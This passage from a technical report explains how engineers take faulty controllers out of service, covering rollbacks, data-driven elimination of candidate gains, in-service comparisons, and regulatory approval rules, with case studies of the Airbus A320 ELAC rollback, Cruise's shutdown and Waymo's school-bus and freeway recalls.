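If a repaired network is no better than the old one, engineers can try another repair or stop using the controller. They may stop using it for a single pick, one kind of item, or one version of its software, or they may stop using it permanently.

### Four ways to take a controller out of use

| Act | Example in the warehouse | Main cost | Evidence that justifies it |
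|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to another controller | A scripted motion finishes one pick | A few seconds of slower work | A single alarm |
| Narrowing the operating domain | People pack all the glass jars | Labour, and no new data on jars | Failures concentrated in situations that somebody can recognise in advance |
| Rollback | The arms return to last month's network | Everything the new version did better | A serious fault that the old version does not have |
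| Retirement | People do all the picking again | The whole benefit of the controller | Repairs that keep failing, or that cost more than the controller is worth |

Switching needs the least evidence because it is easy to undo. If the alarm was false, the learned controller resumes control for the next pick.

Narrowing works only if the excluded situations are easy to identify. The warehouse can recognise a jar from its barcode, and Waymo could take its cars off freeways because freeways are marked on a map. The warehouse has no similar way to identify items the arm is about to grip badly. Narrowing can also be permanent. If the loosely tied bag of marbles comes up once a day and a packer needs one minute to handle it, the work takes about six hours a year, which is probably less time than one round of retraining would take engineers.

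Rolling back a repair also brings back the failures it fixed. In the invented repair that cut heavy-box failures from 60 to 12 a day but raised jar failures from 2 to 20, a rollback would prevent 18 broken jars a day but cause 48 more dropped boxes. It would be worthwhile only if a broken jar is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a dropped box. Having people pack the 500 daily jars would avoid the jar failures and keep the improvement with boxes.

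The old version must also still be compatible with the machine. If the warehouse has changed its cameras since last month, the old network may perform badly on the new pictures. Engineers therefore have to keep the old camera settings and supporting software along with the network's parameters. Even then, nobody has tested the old network on products that arrived after it left service.

Retirement is the hardest to reverse. The arms stop producing recordings of failures and corrections, and the company may no longer employ enough people who can do the picking.

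### Ruling out candidates with recorded data

Before removing a controller, engineers want to know whether any alternative would do better. Trying each one on the machine is slow and can be dangerous. In *The Unfalsified Control Concept and Learning* (1997), Safonov and Tsao showed how to rule out candidates using data the machine has already produced, whichever controller was running at the time.

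A simple controller takes the difference between the reference r, which is the value the machine should reach, and the measured value y. It multiplies this difference by a number K, called the gain, to get its command u:

$$u = K(r - y)$$

Suppose a recording contains the command u = 1 and the measurement y = 0.8, and engineers want to judge gains of 1, 2, 5 and 10. For each gain, they work out which reference would have led to exactly the recorded command:

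$$r = y + \frac{u}{K}$$

With a gain of 1, that reference is 1.8. If engineers had given this controller that reference, it would have sent the machine the same command, and the machine would have produced the same output of 0.8, missing the target by 1.0. If the engineers require a tracking error of at most 25 percent of the reference, they can eliminate this gain without using it.

| Gain | Implied reference | Tracking error | Error as a share of the reference | Result |
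|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 56% | eliminated |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 38% | eliminated |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% | remains |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 11% | remains |

In practice, engineers do this for every moment of a recording, so each candidate gets a whole imagined reference signal, called the fictitious reference. The calculation needs no model of the machine. Engineers choose the reference so that the candidate would have acted exactly as recorded, so the candidate never departs from the recording as it can in a log replay. The drawback is that the test may concern a reference nobody will use. Eliminating a gain of 1 for its performance at a reference of 1.8 makes sense only if the 25 percent rule is supposed to hold there too.

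When engineers run the calculation while the system is operating, they can switch to a remaining candidate as soon as new data rule out the controller in use. *Unfalsified Control Theory*, a reading list from the University of Southern California, includes design studies of this approach for a two-jointed robot arm and a missile autopilot.

Later recordings may still eliminate a candidate that has survived so far. Suppose the next recording again has u = 1, but y is 0.5. A gain of 5 now implies a reference of 0.7 and an error of 29 percent, so it is also eliminated. If a third recording has u = 1 and y = 0.2, a gain of 10 implies a reference of 0.3 and an error of 33 percent, and no candidates remain. The engineers then have to add candidates, relax the 25 percent rule or examine the machine. Here they should start with the machine, because the same command now produces only a quarter of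 the original response, and a failing motor is a more likely explanation than four bad gains.

A gain of 1,000 would have passed all three tests, but on many real machines a gain that high causes violent shaking because the controller overreacts to every small error. *Simple controller design to achieve iso-damping robustness* (2024) notes that an established method of tuning controllers with fictitious references can produce controllers that make the machine unstable. It proposes a score that should become extremely large for such controllers, so engineers can reject them before installation.

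For some machines, recorded data can also show that a candidate controller is stable. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) gives a test for linear systems, in which the combined effect of several causes is the sum of their separate effects. Suppose engineers have two recordings that each start with the machine 1 unit away from its target. In the first, the motor does nothing and the deviation grows to 1.2. In the second, the motor pushes with a force of 1 in the wrong direction and the deviation grows to 2.2. A candidate controller would push back with a force of 0.5. The engineers can calculate the result by taking 1.5 times the first recording minus 0.5 times the second. The starting deviation is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, the push is −0.5, and the new deviation is 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7. The deviation shrinks by 30 percent per step, so the candidate is stable. A weaker candidate that pushes back with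 0.1 gives 1.32 − 0.22 = 1.1, so the deviation grows and the engineers can reject it. The full method handles many variables at once, but the recordings have to be varied enough, and noise or non-linear behaviour weakens the conclusion.

Neither method is easy to apply to the warehouse's network. It takes in pictures and outputs whole sequences of movements, so engineers usually can't work out a single reference from a recorded command. They can still use these methods on the simpler controllers that turn the network's planned movements into motor currents. To compare two versions of the network itself, they mostly have to put both to work.

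### Comparing two versions in service

Engineers can run a new version of a controller alongside the one in service and remove whichever does worse. The main danger is removing a good controller because of a few unlucky runs. A robot-arm controller that succeeds in 80 percent of its runs has a 12 percent chance of succeeding in six or fewer of ten runs.

Engineers can limit this risk by choosing a stopping rule before the comparison starts. Suppose the warehouse assigns each pick at random to one of the two versions and removes whichever version is first to get a set number of failures ahead of the other. The version in service fails on 1 percent of picks and the challenger on 0.5 percent, so each failure has a one-in-three chance of being the challenger's. If the required lead is d failures, the chance of removing the better version is

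$$\frac{1}{1+2^d}$$

where the 2 is the ratio of the two failure rates.

| Required lead in failures | Chance of removing the better version | Average number of picks, both versions together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 130 |
| 2 | 20% | 480 |
| 3 | 11% | 930 |
| 5 | 3% | 1,900 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 2,800 |

A manager who removes the first version to drop something will remove the better one a third of the time. Waiting until one version has dropped five more items than the other cuts this to 3 percent and takes less than five hours of warehouse work. The rule always removes one version, even if the two are equally good, so being kept is weaker evidence of improvement than a significant result in a test with a fixed number of picks. This matters little if the engineers only need to choose which version to keep.

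Engineers who plan a fixed-length test but check the results along the way, stopping as soon as they see a difference, are more likely to find one that isn't real. If two versions are equally good and engineers apply an ordinary 5 percent significance test ten times at equal intervals, the chance of finding a difference at least once is about 19 percent.

Counting failures is a reasonable way to compare versions that drop boxes. If the challenger swings an arm into an aisle where people walk, though, engineers should stop it immediately and investigate rather than wait for a lead of five. One such event does not show that the challenger is worse on average, since the other version might have done the same, but somebody could be injured while engineers wait for better evidence.

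### The Airbus A320 rollback

The largest recent rollback of a controller followed a single event. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to the investigation record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site, the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened as control passed from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers run conventional software, not a learned controller, and move the surfaces that tilt the aircraft up and down and roll it from side to side.

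Twenty-nine days later, Airbus told airlines to replace version L104 of the software with its predecessor, L103+, before the next flight (*Removal of ELAC B L104*, 2025). It had found that solar flares could disturb one type of computer, the ELAC B, when it ran L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus stated that no earlier version had this weakness.

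About 6,000 aircraft needed the change. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that most needed only the old software reloaded, but about 1,000 of the oldest needed different hardware. American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to change by the next morning. Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each cancelled around 90 flights, and Avianca, with 70 percent of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change, according to Airbus (2025).

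The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US version of the order, estimates three hours of labour per aircraft, or $255. At that rate, labour for all 6,000 aircraft would cost about $1.5 million, far less than one new A320. Hardware and cancelled flights would have added a good deal to the cost, but even a small chance of losing an aircraft justified it.

L104 was itself a safety upgrade. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) describes it as a way to reduce the threat of pilots losing control in flight. It limited how far the nose could rise in a backup mode that normally lacks this protection, and it kept other protections working after certain double failures. Airlines that went back to L103+ presumably lost these protections. The exchange seems reasonable, because the protections help only after something else has gone wrong, while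 the new weakness could affect an aircraft with no other fault.

Airbus and the regulators acted before anyone had established the cause. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the sun, gives the most likely trigger as a single high-energy particle, which can flip one bit in a computer's memory. But EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which renewed the European order in July, still described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". A period without further events since the rollback can't settle the cause either, because one event in such a large fleet is too few to reveal a change in the rate. Confidence in the rollback therefore rests mainly on Airbus' analysis of the software. That analysis would be harder with a neural network, because engineers couldn't tell from a list of changed parameters which situations the older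 version handles better.

A rollback must also prevent the faulty version from being reinstalled. The directive from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bars airlines from reinstalling L104 on the aircraft they have changed and identifies the affected computers by part number. Without such a ban, a mechanic could reintroduce the weakness by fitting a spare computer. The July directive also allows approved versions other than L103+, so the rollback did not commit airlines to the old software permanently.

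### How Cruise's robotaxis left service

Cruise, the robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had a software fix about a month after its worst known crash, but it never brought its driverless service back to full operation. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and the impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car then dragged the pedestrian, according to Just Auto's *Cruise recalls all cars off the road*. A subsystem of Cruise's software detected collisions and selected the car's response. In many cases it made the car pull over out of traffic, which is sensible after a minor bump but dangerous when somebody is under the car.

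On 24 October 2023, the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so the controller could still drive in California, but only with a person ready to take over. Cruise responded by halting its robotaxi service across the United States.

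The DMV gave several grounds for the suspension, including that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the department found the company had failed to disclose the full details of the crash. *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns* reports that Cruise disputed this and said it had shared the video promptly. Better software could address the finding about the cars but not restore the regulator's trust in what the company said.

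Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* of 2 November 2023 covered 950 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. Cruise had already updated its supervised test cars, according to its statement in Autonomous Vehicle International, and *NHTSA Recall #23E086000* records that the driverless cars were to get the update before returning to service. Rolling back to an earlier version would probably not have helped, because Cruise may have had no recent version without the fault. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists production dates for the affected software from October 2021 to October 2023.

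The company kept correcting its software after that. In August 2024 it recalled 1,194 units because cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, and *Software may cause unexpected braking* lists the remedy as complete. Four months later, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) reports that GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, and S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* puts the expected saving at more than $1 billion a year.

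GM ended the service for commercial reasons, so the closure does not show that engineers could not make the controller safe enough. The crash and the suspension probably still mattered, since rebuilding public service and regaining permits takes more time and money than continuing a running service. Part of the work survived because GM merged Cruise's technical staff with its own team for driver assistance in personal cars.

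### When repair no longer pays

Well-documented removals of learned controllers from factories and warehouses are much harder to find. Aircraft makers and robotaxi companies have to report safety defects to regulators, who publish the reports. A company that switches off its warehouse robot arms because they drop too many boxes usually has no such duty and little reason to publicise the decision.

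Commercially, that decision depends on whether the arms save more than their failures cost. Suppose each robotic pick in the invented warehouse saves 10 cents compared with a human one, and each failure costs $8. At 10,000 picks and 100 failures a day, the arms save $1,000 and lose $800, for a net saving of $200 a day. If the failure rate rises from 1 percent to 1.25 percent, the net saving falls to zero.

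A repair that cuts daily failures from 100 to 50 would save another $400 a day. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in 250 days. If engineers give it an even chance of working, the expected saving drops to $200 a day, which would take about 500 days to cover the cost. The warehouse may then prefer to retire the arms, even if their controller succeeds on 99 percent of its picks and has never hurt anyone.

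## Who decides whether a revised controller may return to service?

If the warehouse's engineers retrain the network overnight, the managers can return it to service the next morning, provided they meet general workplace safety rules. Makers of cars and medical devices also have to satisfy a regulator. Depending on the country and the product, they may be allowed to change the software and report it, or they may need approval either for a plan of future changes or for each important change.

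### Changing first and reporting afterwards

US federal law leaves the decision mostly to the maker. The safety agency NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve vehicle technology in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated car drives, so revised driving software does not have to pass a federal driving test. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), NHTSA announced in July 2026 a three-year project to gather data for the first such standard.

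When a maker finds a safety defect, it has to recall the vehicles. For software, a recall seldom involves taking a car anywhere, because the maker can send the new version over a wireless connection. The procedure has four steps:

1. The maker decides that a defect affects safety, or NHTSA decides this for it.
2. Within five working days, the maker files a report with NHTSA, a deadline set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *49 C.F.R. PART 573*. As *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall* explains, the public report describes the defect, the vehicles affected, the events that led to the decision, the remedy and the schedule.
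3. The maker provides the remedy free of charge.
4. NHTSA monitors whether the remedy is safe and effective.

A company can release a software fix before it reports the defect. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed its school-bus recall in December, so cars running the revised software were already carrying passengers when NHTSA received the report. The five-day reporting limit also starts only once someone has decided that the defect affects safety, which can take much longer than five days.

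NHTSA has limited power over the choice of remedy. The law firm Honigman's *Part III Navigating NHTSA* explains that the agency must hold a hearing before it can force a maker to adopt a different remedy, and that it usually defers to the maker. If vehicles keep failing after the repair, NHTSA can open an investigation called a recall query, as it did in November 2026 for Waymo's school-bus software.

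A recall query can include NHTSA's own tests. In 2024 the agency examined a software update that Tesla had issued because its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, did not do enough to prevent driver misuse. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. When NHTSA covered the camera in cars with and without the update, it could not find a difference in when the driver warnings began.

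Other queries rely more on the maker's figures. The Brake Report describes one about whether Ford's recall for a hydraulic line fault covered enough vans. NHTSA closed it without further action after accepting Ford's prediction, based on its data, that fewer than 0.25 percent of the vans left out of the recall would fail over 10 years.

Queries also take time, and opening one does not by itself take any vehicle off the road. NHTSA opened one query in June 2025 and closed it five and a half months later. The agency's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) for that query lists 63 reports connected with failures after a 2019 recall.

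To notice failures sooner, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that happen while automated driving is on or within 30 seconds after it was on. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), they have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist being hit, sets off an airbag or, for automated cars, leads to a vehicle being towed. They report less serious crashes of automated cars monthly, for instance those that probably caused more than $1,000 in damage. A late or false report can cost a company $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

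The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anybody does not trigger a report, even if a child is about to cross. NHTSA can investigate such events, but somebody else has to report them.

### What a permit adds

A state can restrict a robotaxi company much faster through its permit. California rewrote its rules in April 2026, and the state's DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, when public safety requires it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

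California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* does not require approval for a software revision by itself. A company needs an amended permit if it wants its cars to use a new type of road or a new area, drive more than 15 mph above the approved top speed, operate at different hours, or operate without an existing restriction, such as one on bad weather. Such a change also requires an updated safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the cars are safe) and, for ordinary cars, at least 25,000 miles of testing.

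By the zero-failure rule, 25,000 miles without a failure support only the claim that failures occur less than once in about 8,300 miles. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week could still have 240 failures a week, and it would cover 25,000 miles in about two hours. Because those miles are weak evidence by themselves, the decision depends mostly on the safety case.

California regulates outdated driving software more strictly than new software. The maker of a privately owned automated car must not let the car drive itself on public roads until it has the latest validated safety updates. The maker must also send the California DMV a copy of any federal defect report on the day it files the report. The department may then immediately suspend the permit for vehicles under an open recall of their driving software. The risk of suspension gives the maker a reason to finish the update before filing.

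The department restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026, barring its driverless cars from all California freeways after three of them entered a construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions taken after similar incidents in May. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action. It can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

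Waymo also stopped offering freeway rides in other states but continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 NHTSA, the federal regulator, dropped a proposed voluntary programme for overseeing automated vehicles. But a month later, NHTSA exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from parts of eight equipment standards. The exemption's conditions allow NHTSA to issue "Operational Authorizations" and expand them as the software matures. This arrangement is closer to a permit than to a recall, but it applies only to Zoox, which needed an exemption.

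### Approving the plan instead of the version

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical devices before sale, and a significant change usually needs a new application. A company that retrains its software every few months would have to apply again and again. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to approve a list of future changes along with the device. The FDA calls such a list a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

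- The description of modifications lists each planned change, and states whether the change will happen automatically and whether it will be the same for every device.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

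Suppose a company sells a learned controller that doses insulin for adults with type 1 diabetes. Under its plan, the company may retrain the network once a year on data from adult users, with the same glucose sensor. In a prescribed set of simulations and a small trial, the new version must keep patients in the target glucose range for at least as long as the old one, without causing dangerous lows more often in any age group.

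The company retrains the network, and time in the target range rises from 70 to 74 percent. Dangerous lows stay the same or fall in every age group. The company can release this version without a new application, because it made a listed change and the result passed the agreed tests.

The engineers then find that the same network seems to work well for six-year-olds. However good the results look, the company needs a new application to sell the device for children that young, because the plan does not cover a change in who the device is for. The company also could not release a version for adults that reduced lows on average but increased them among people over 65, because that version would fail the plan's test.

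The FDA therefore approves the test once, and the company applies it to each version. But if the plan omits a dangerous situation, such as a sensor that reads low during exercise, a version can pass the test and still handle that situation badly. The company usually needs another FDA review to change the plan after discovering such a problem.

### Approving each important change

In much of the world, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before its maker can sell it. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires makers to have a certified system for managing software updates. Before each release, the maker has to work out whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority must first extend the approval or grant a new one. The maker can release a new map colour at once, but may have to wait for approval to change how an approved system brakes.

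The United Nations' vehicle forum has also been preparing a regulation for automated driving in general, which includes monitoring and reporting while vehicles are in service. A working group agreed on a draft in January 2026 for a vote in June. UN vehicle regulations take effect about six months after governments receive formal notice, so even if this one is adopted promptly, it would not take effect until around January 2027.

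The European Union already has rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires the maker to run a safety management system, monitor its vehicles in service and report serious safety problems to the authorities. As under the UN rules, the maker must go back to the authority with any change that affects the approval.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will make one company responsible for each authorised vehicle. The company will have to ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally after it enters service, and the government will be able to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, including how to treat updates. As of December 2026 the full scheme does not yet apply, and the government has aimed to start it in the second half of 2027. A separate permit scheme allows earlier pilots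 of driverless passenger services.

China's requirements for an update depend on what it changes. Under a system its industry ministry set up in 2022, a carmaker must file every over-the-air update before sending it out. If the update affects safety, energy use or emissions, the carmaker must also submit test evidence. If it changes automated driving at level 3 or above, where the car does all the driving at least some of the time, the ministry must approve it. In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened these rules and barred carmakers from using updates to conceal defects. An update that fixes a safety defect must also go through the recall procedure.

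### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as a controller that serves as a safety component in a city's water supply. The supplier must design the controller so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override it and stop it. The organisation using the controller must assign competent people to oversee it, and they should be aware of automation bias.

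After the sale, the supplier must collect data on the system's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the rules, but a change that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment does not count as substantial. This is similar to the FDA's plan.

None of these duties applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Cars will remain mostly under vehicle law even after those dates, because the Act exempts them from its direct requirements and leaves the EU to add similar ones to the vehicle rules.

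| Rules | Who must agree before revised software goes into service | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recalls | Nobody outside the company | Yes |
| California permits | The DMV, for new roads, areas, hours or higher speeds, or to lift a restriction | Yes |
| FDA change plans | The FDA, once for the whole plan | Yes |
| UN Regulation No. 156 and EU vehicle rules | The approval authority, if the change affects the approval | Yes |
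| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Depends on later regulations | Not the full scheme |
| China's update rules | The industry ministry, for automated driving at level 3 or above | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | The supplier or an outside assessor, for substantial changes | No |

### Should a fix wait for approval?

Waymo's response to the school-bus failures shows why a company would want to release a fix at once. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company had moved quickly once it identified the problem, and that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). If he was right, a three-month review would have kept worse software on the road in the meantime.

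In Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026), NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison argues for a similar balance for automated vehicles in general, removing unnecessary barriers while enforcing the rules strongly and developing performance requirements. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy sent Congress a letter in July 2026 asking it to speed up development and prevent a patchwork of state laws. The letter also called for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing.

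When failures are frequent and minor, as in the warehouse, holding repairs back for review can cause more failures than it prevents. Suppose a typical repair prevents 50 failed picks a day and a review takes 30 days. Each good repair's wait then allows 1,500 avoidable failures. If 1 repair in 25 is bad and the review catches every one, delaying the 24 good repairs allows 36,000 failures, so the bad one would have to cause at least that many to make the reviews worthwhile. Even arms that failed on every pick would take more than three days to reach that number, and somebody would switch them off on the first. Review can be worth the delay when a single failure could kill someone, because a rollback cannot undo a death.

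Critics doubt that makers should judge their own repairs. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, wrote in March 2026 that policy should rest on rigorous oversight instead of "unverified assurances from industry". Its members may lose work to driverless lorries, but the objection does not depend on that interest. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services.

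Austin's school district made a more limited demand in November 2025, asking Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses until it had finished its updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district said that Waymo refused. No company can guarantee that a learned controller will never fail, so the condition, taken literally, would have kept the cars off the roads at those times indefinitely. But a pause until the cars met an agreed standard would have let Waymo install the fix immediately without testing it around schoolchildren.

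That removes much of the conflict between speed and caution, since the argument for speed depends on the old version staying in service while the new one awaits approval. California's freeway restriction follows the same approach. Waymo may revise its software freely and test it on freeways with a person at the wheel, but it needs the department's agreement before it resumes driverless trips there. The rules don't require a set number of miles or construction zones. The company submits data on how it has addressed the problem, and the department decides whether the data are satisfactory.

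## Have software corrections to robotaxis held?

By 17 November 2025, every driverless Waymo car had a software fix to stop it from passing stopped school buses, and by 29 June 2026, every one had a fix to stop it from driving into freeway construction zones. Waymo's cars did both again after the fixes. How badly each fix failed depends on what it changed and on how many stopped buses or closed lanes the cars met before and after it.

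### Why a stopped car set off again

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing, a stop arm out on the left and a crossing arm out at the front. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and away down the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a local television station showed video of the incident.

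Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA for its December recall of 3,067 vehicles. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025 introduced a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road while the school bus's lights were still flashing.

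According to Waymo, the feature that clears the road was not new. It began to cause trouble because another part of the software started giving it different predictions. This kind of regression is hard to test for, because each part could have passed tests on its own.

Waymo's fleet monitoring picked up the first known case, also on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October the company saw such events becoming more frequent, and its engineers found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The fleet received it in stages from 5 to 17 November, so the last car was updated 56 days after the first known event. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. The last citation was on 14 November.

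The recall form lists no interim measure for those 56 days, though Austin's school district had requested one. The district had counted 19 violations, including one in which, NPR reports, the car drove past just after a student had crossed in front of it and while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to pause from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but Waymo refused, according to Particle.news' *Waymo to Recall Robotaxi Software as Feds Expand Probe Into School‑Bus Violations* (2025). Those hours add up to about a third of the day and include both rush hours, so the pause would have cost Waymo a good deal of business.

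On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those hours, as the district had requested, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The fix was by then a week old. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after looking at factors that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

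### After the school-bus update

Violations continued after the fix, though early accounts disagree on how many. Particle.news reports at least five after 17 November. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports five in November and another on 1 December. Some cars still ran the old software until 17 November, so violations before then may not be evidence against the fix, but the one on 1 December is.

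More incidents followed in the new year. The NTSB is investigating those in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, among others. In the 12 January incident, a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer.

That case points to a likely reason why the fix fell short. Waymo had changed a priority so that staying stopped for a school bus outranked getting out of another vehicle's way. This helps only if the car has recognised the bus and its signals and has not received a wrong answer about them. The same release included other improvements for school buses, but Waymo has not published what they were. The early counts also suggest a possible second reason. Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault, while the Austin district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another 6. Some of the other 13 violations may not have led to a citation, but some may have had a cause that the fix never addressed.

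On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to judge whether the remedy was adequate and find out what caused the later incidents. Reuters reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA opened it mainly because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

A count like that, like any other, needs an exposure figure. The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, about two months before the fix, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year after the fix. Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the fix even if it had cut the rate by two-thirds. But the fix did not end the violations. If NHTSA's total includes the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the old software, at least 13 incidents came later.

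Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This does not contradict NHTSA. The recall remedy may have failed, with most of the later incidents happening between November 2025 and March 2026, and further updates may then have fixed what it missed.

How good is the evidence for the successors? From April to early November, leaving out the summer holidays, there were roughly 20 school weeks. At the rate of autumn 2025, about 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have produced around 30. Getting none by luck is practically impossible. So if the cameras on the buses kept running, and somebody kept checking the recordings and writing citations as before, the cars must have improved a great deal. The doubt is about those conditions, and outsiders could settle it with four pieces of information:

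- how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met each week, for each version of the software
- how many of those buses the cars passed, whether or not anyone wrote a citation
- whether Waymo had changed its routes or hours to avoid school buses
- how many bus cameras were recording, and who reviewed the pictures

If the cars met 3,000 stopped buses and passed none, the zero-failure rule would give 95 percent confidence that they pass fewer than 1 in 1,000. If they met only 60 and passed none, the upper limit would be 1 in 20.

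The counts should come at least partly from the bus cameras, because Waymo's own logs miss any bus that the software failed to recognise. The cameras also record other drivers, which would allow a fair comparison with Waymo on the same streets. Waymo's Safety Board looked at the rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the recall form doesn't include them.

### Freeway construction zones

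The freeway failures began in Phoenix. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car drove past ramp closure signs and entered a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. Road crews had planned the closures in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars were alerted to closures and responded to them.

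On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, bringing the total to 13 entries in 38 days. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS San Francisco that his car sped up through a construction zone that month while police pursued it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* adds that the car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

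Waymo gave two reasons for the May entries. Some cars had failed to recognise the construction zone. Others had put too much weight on avoiding a different freeway hazard and moved away from it into the closed lane. The second problem resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases the software had two sensible aims and prioritised the wrong one in an unusual scene.

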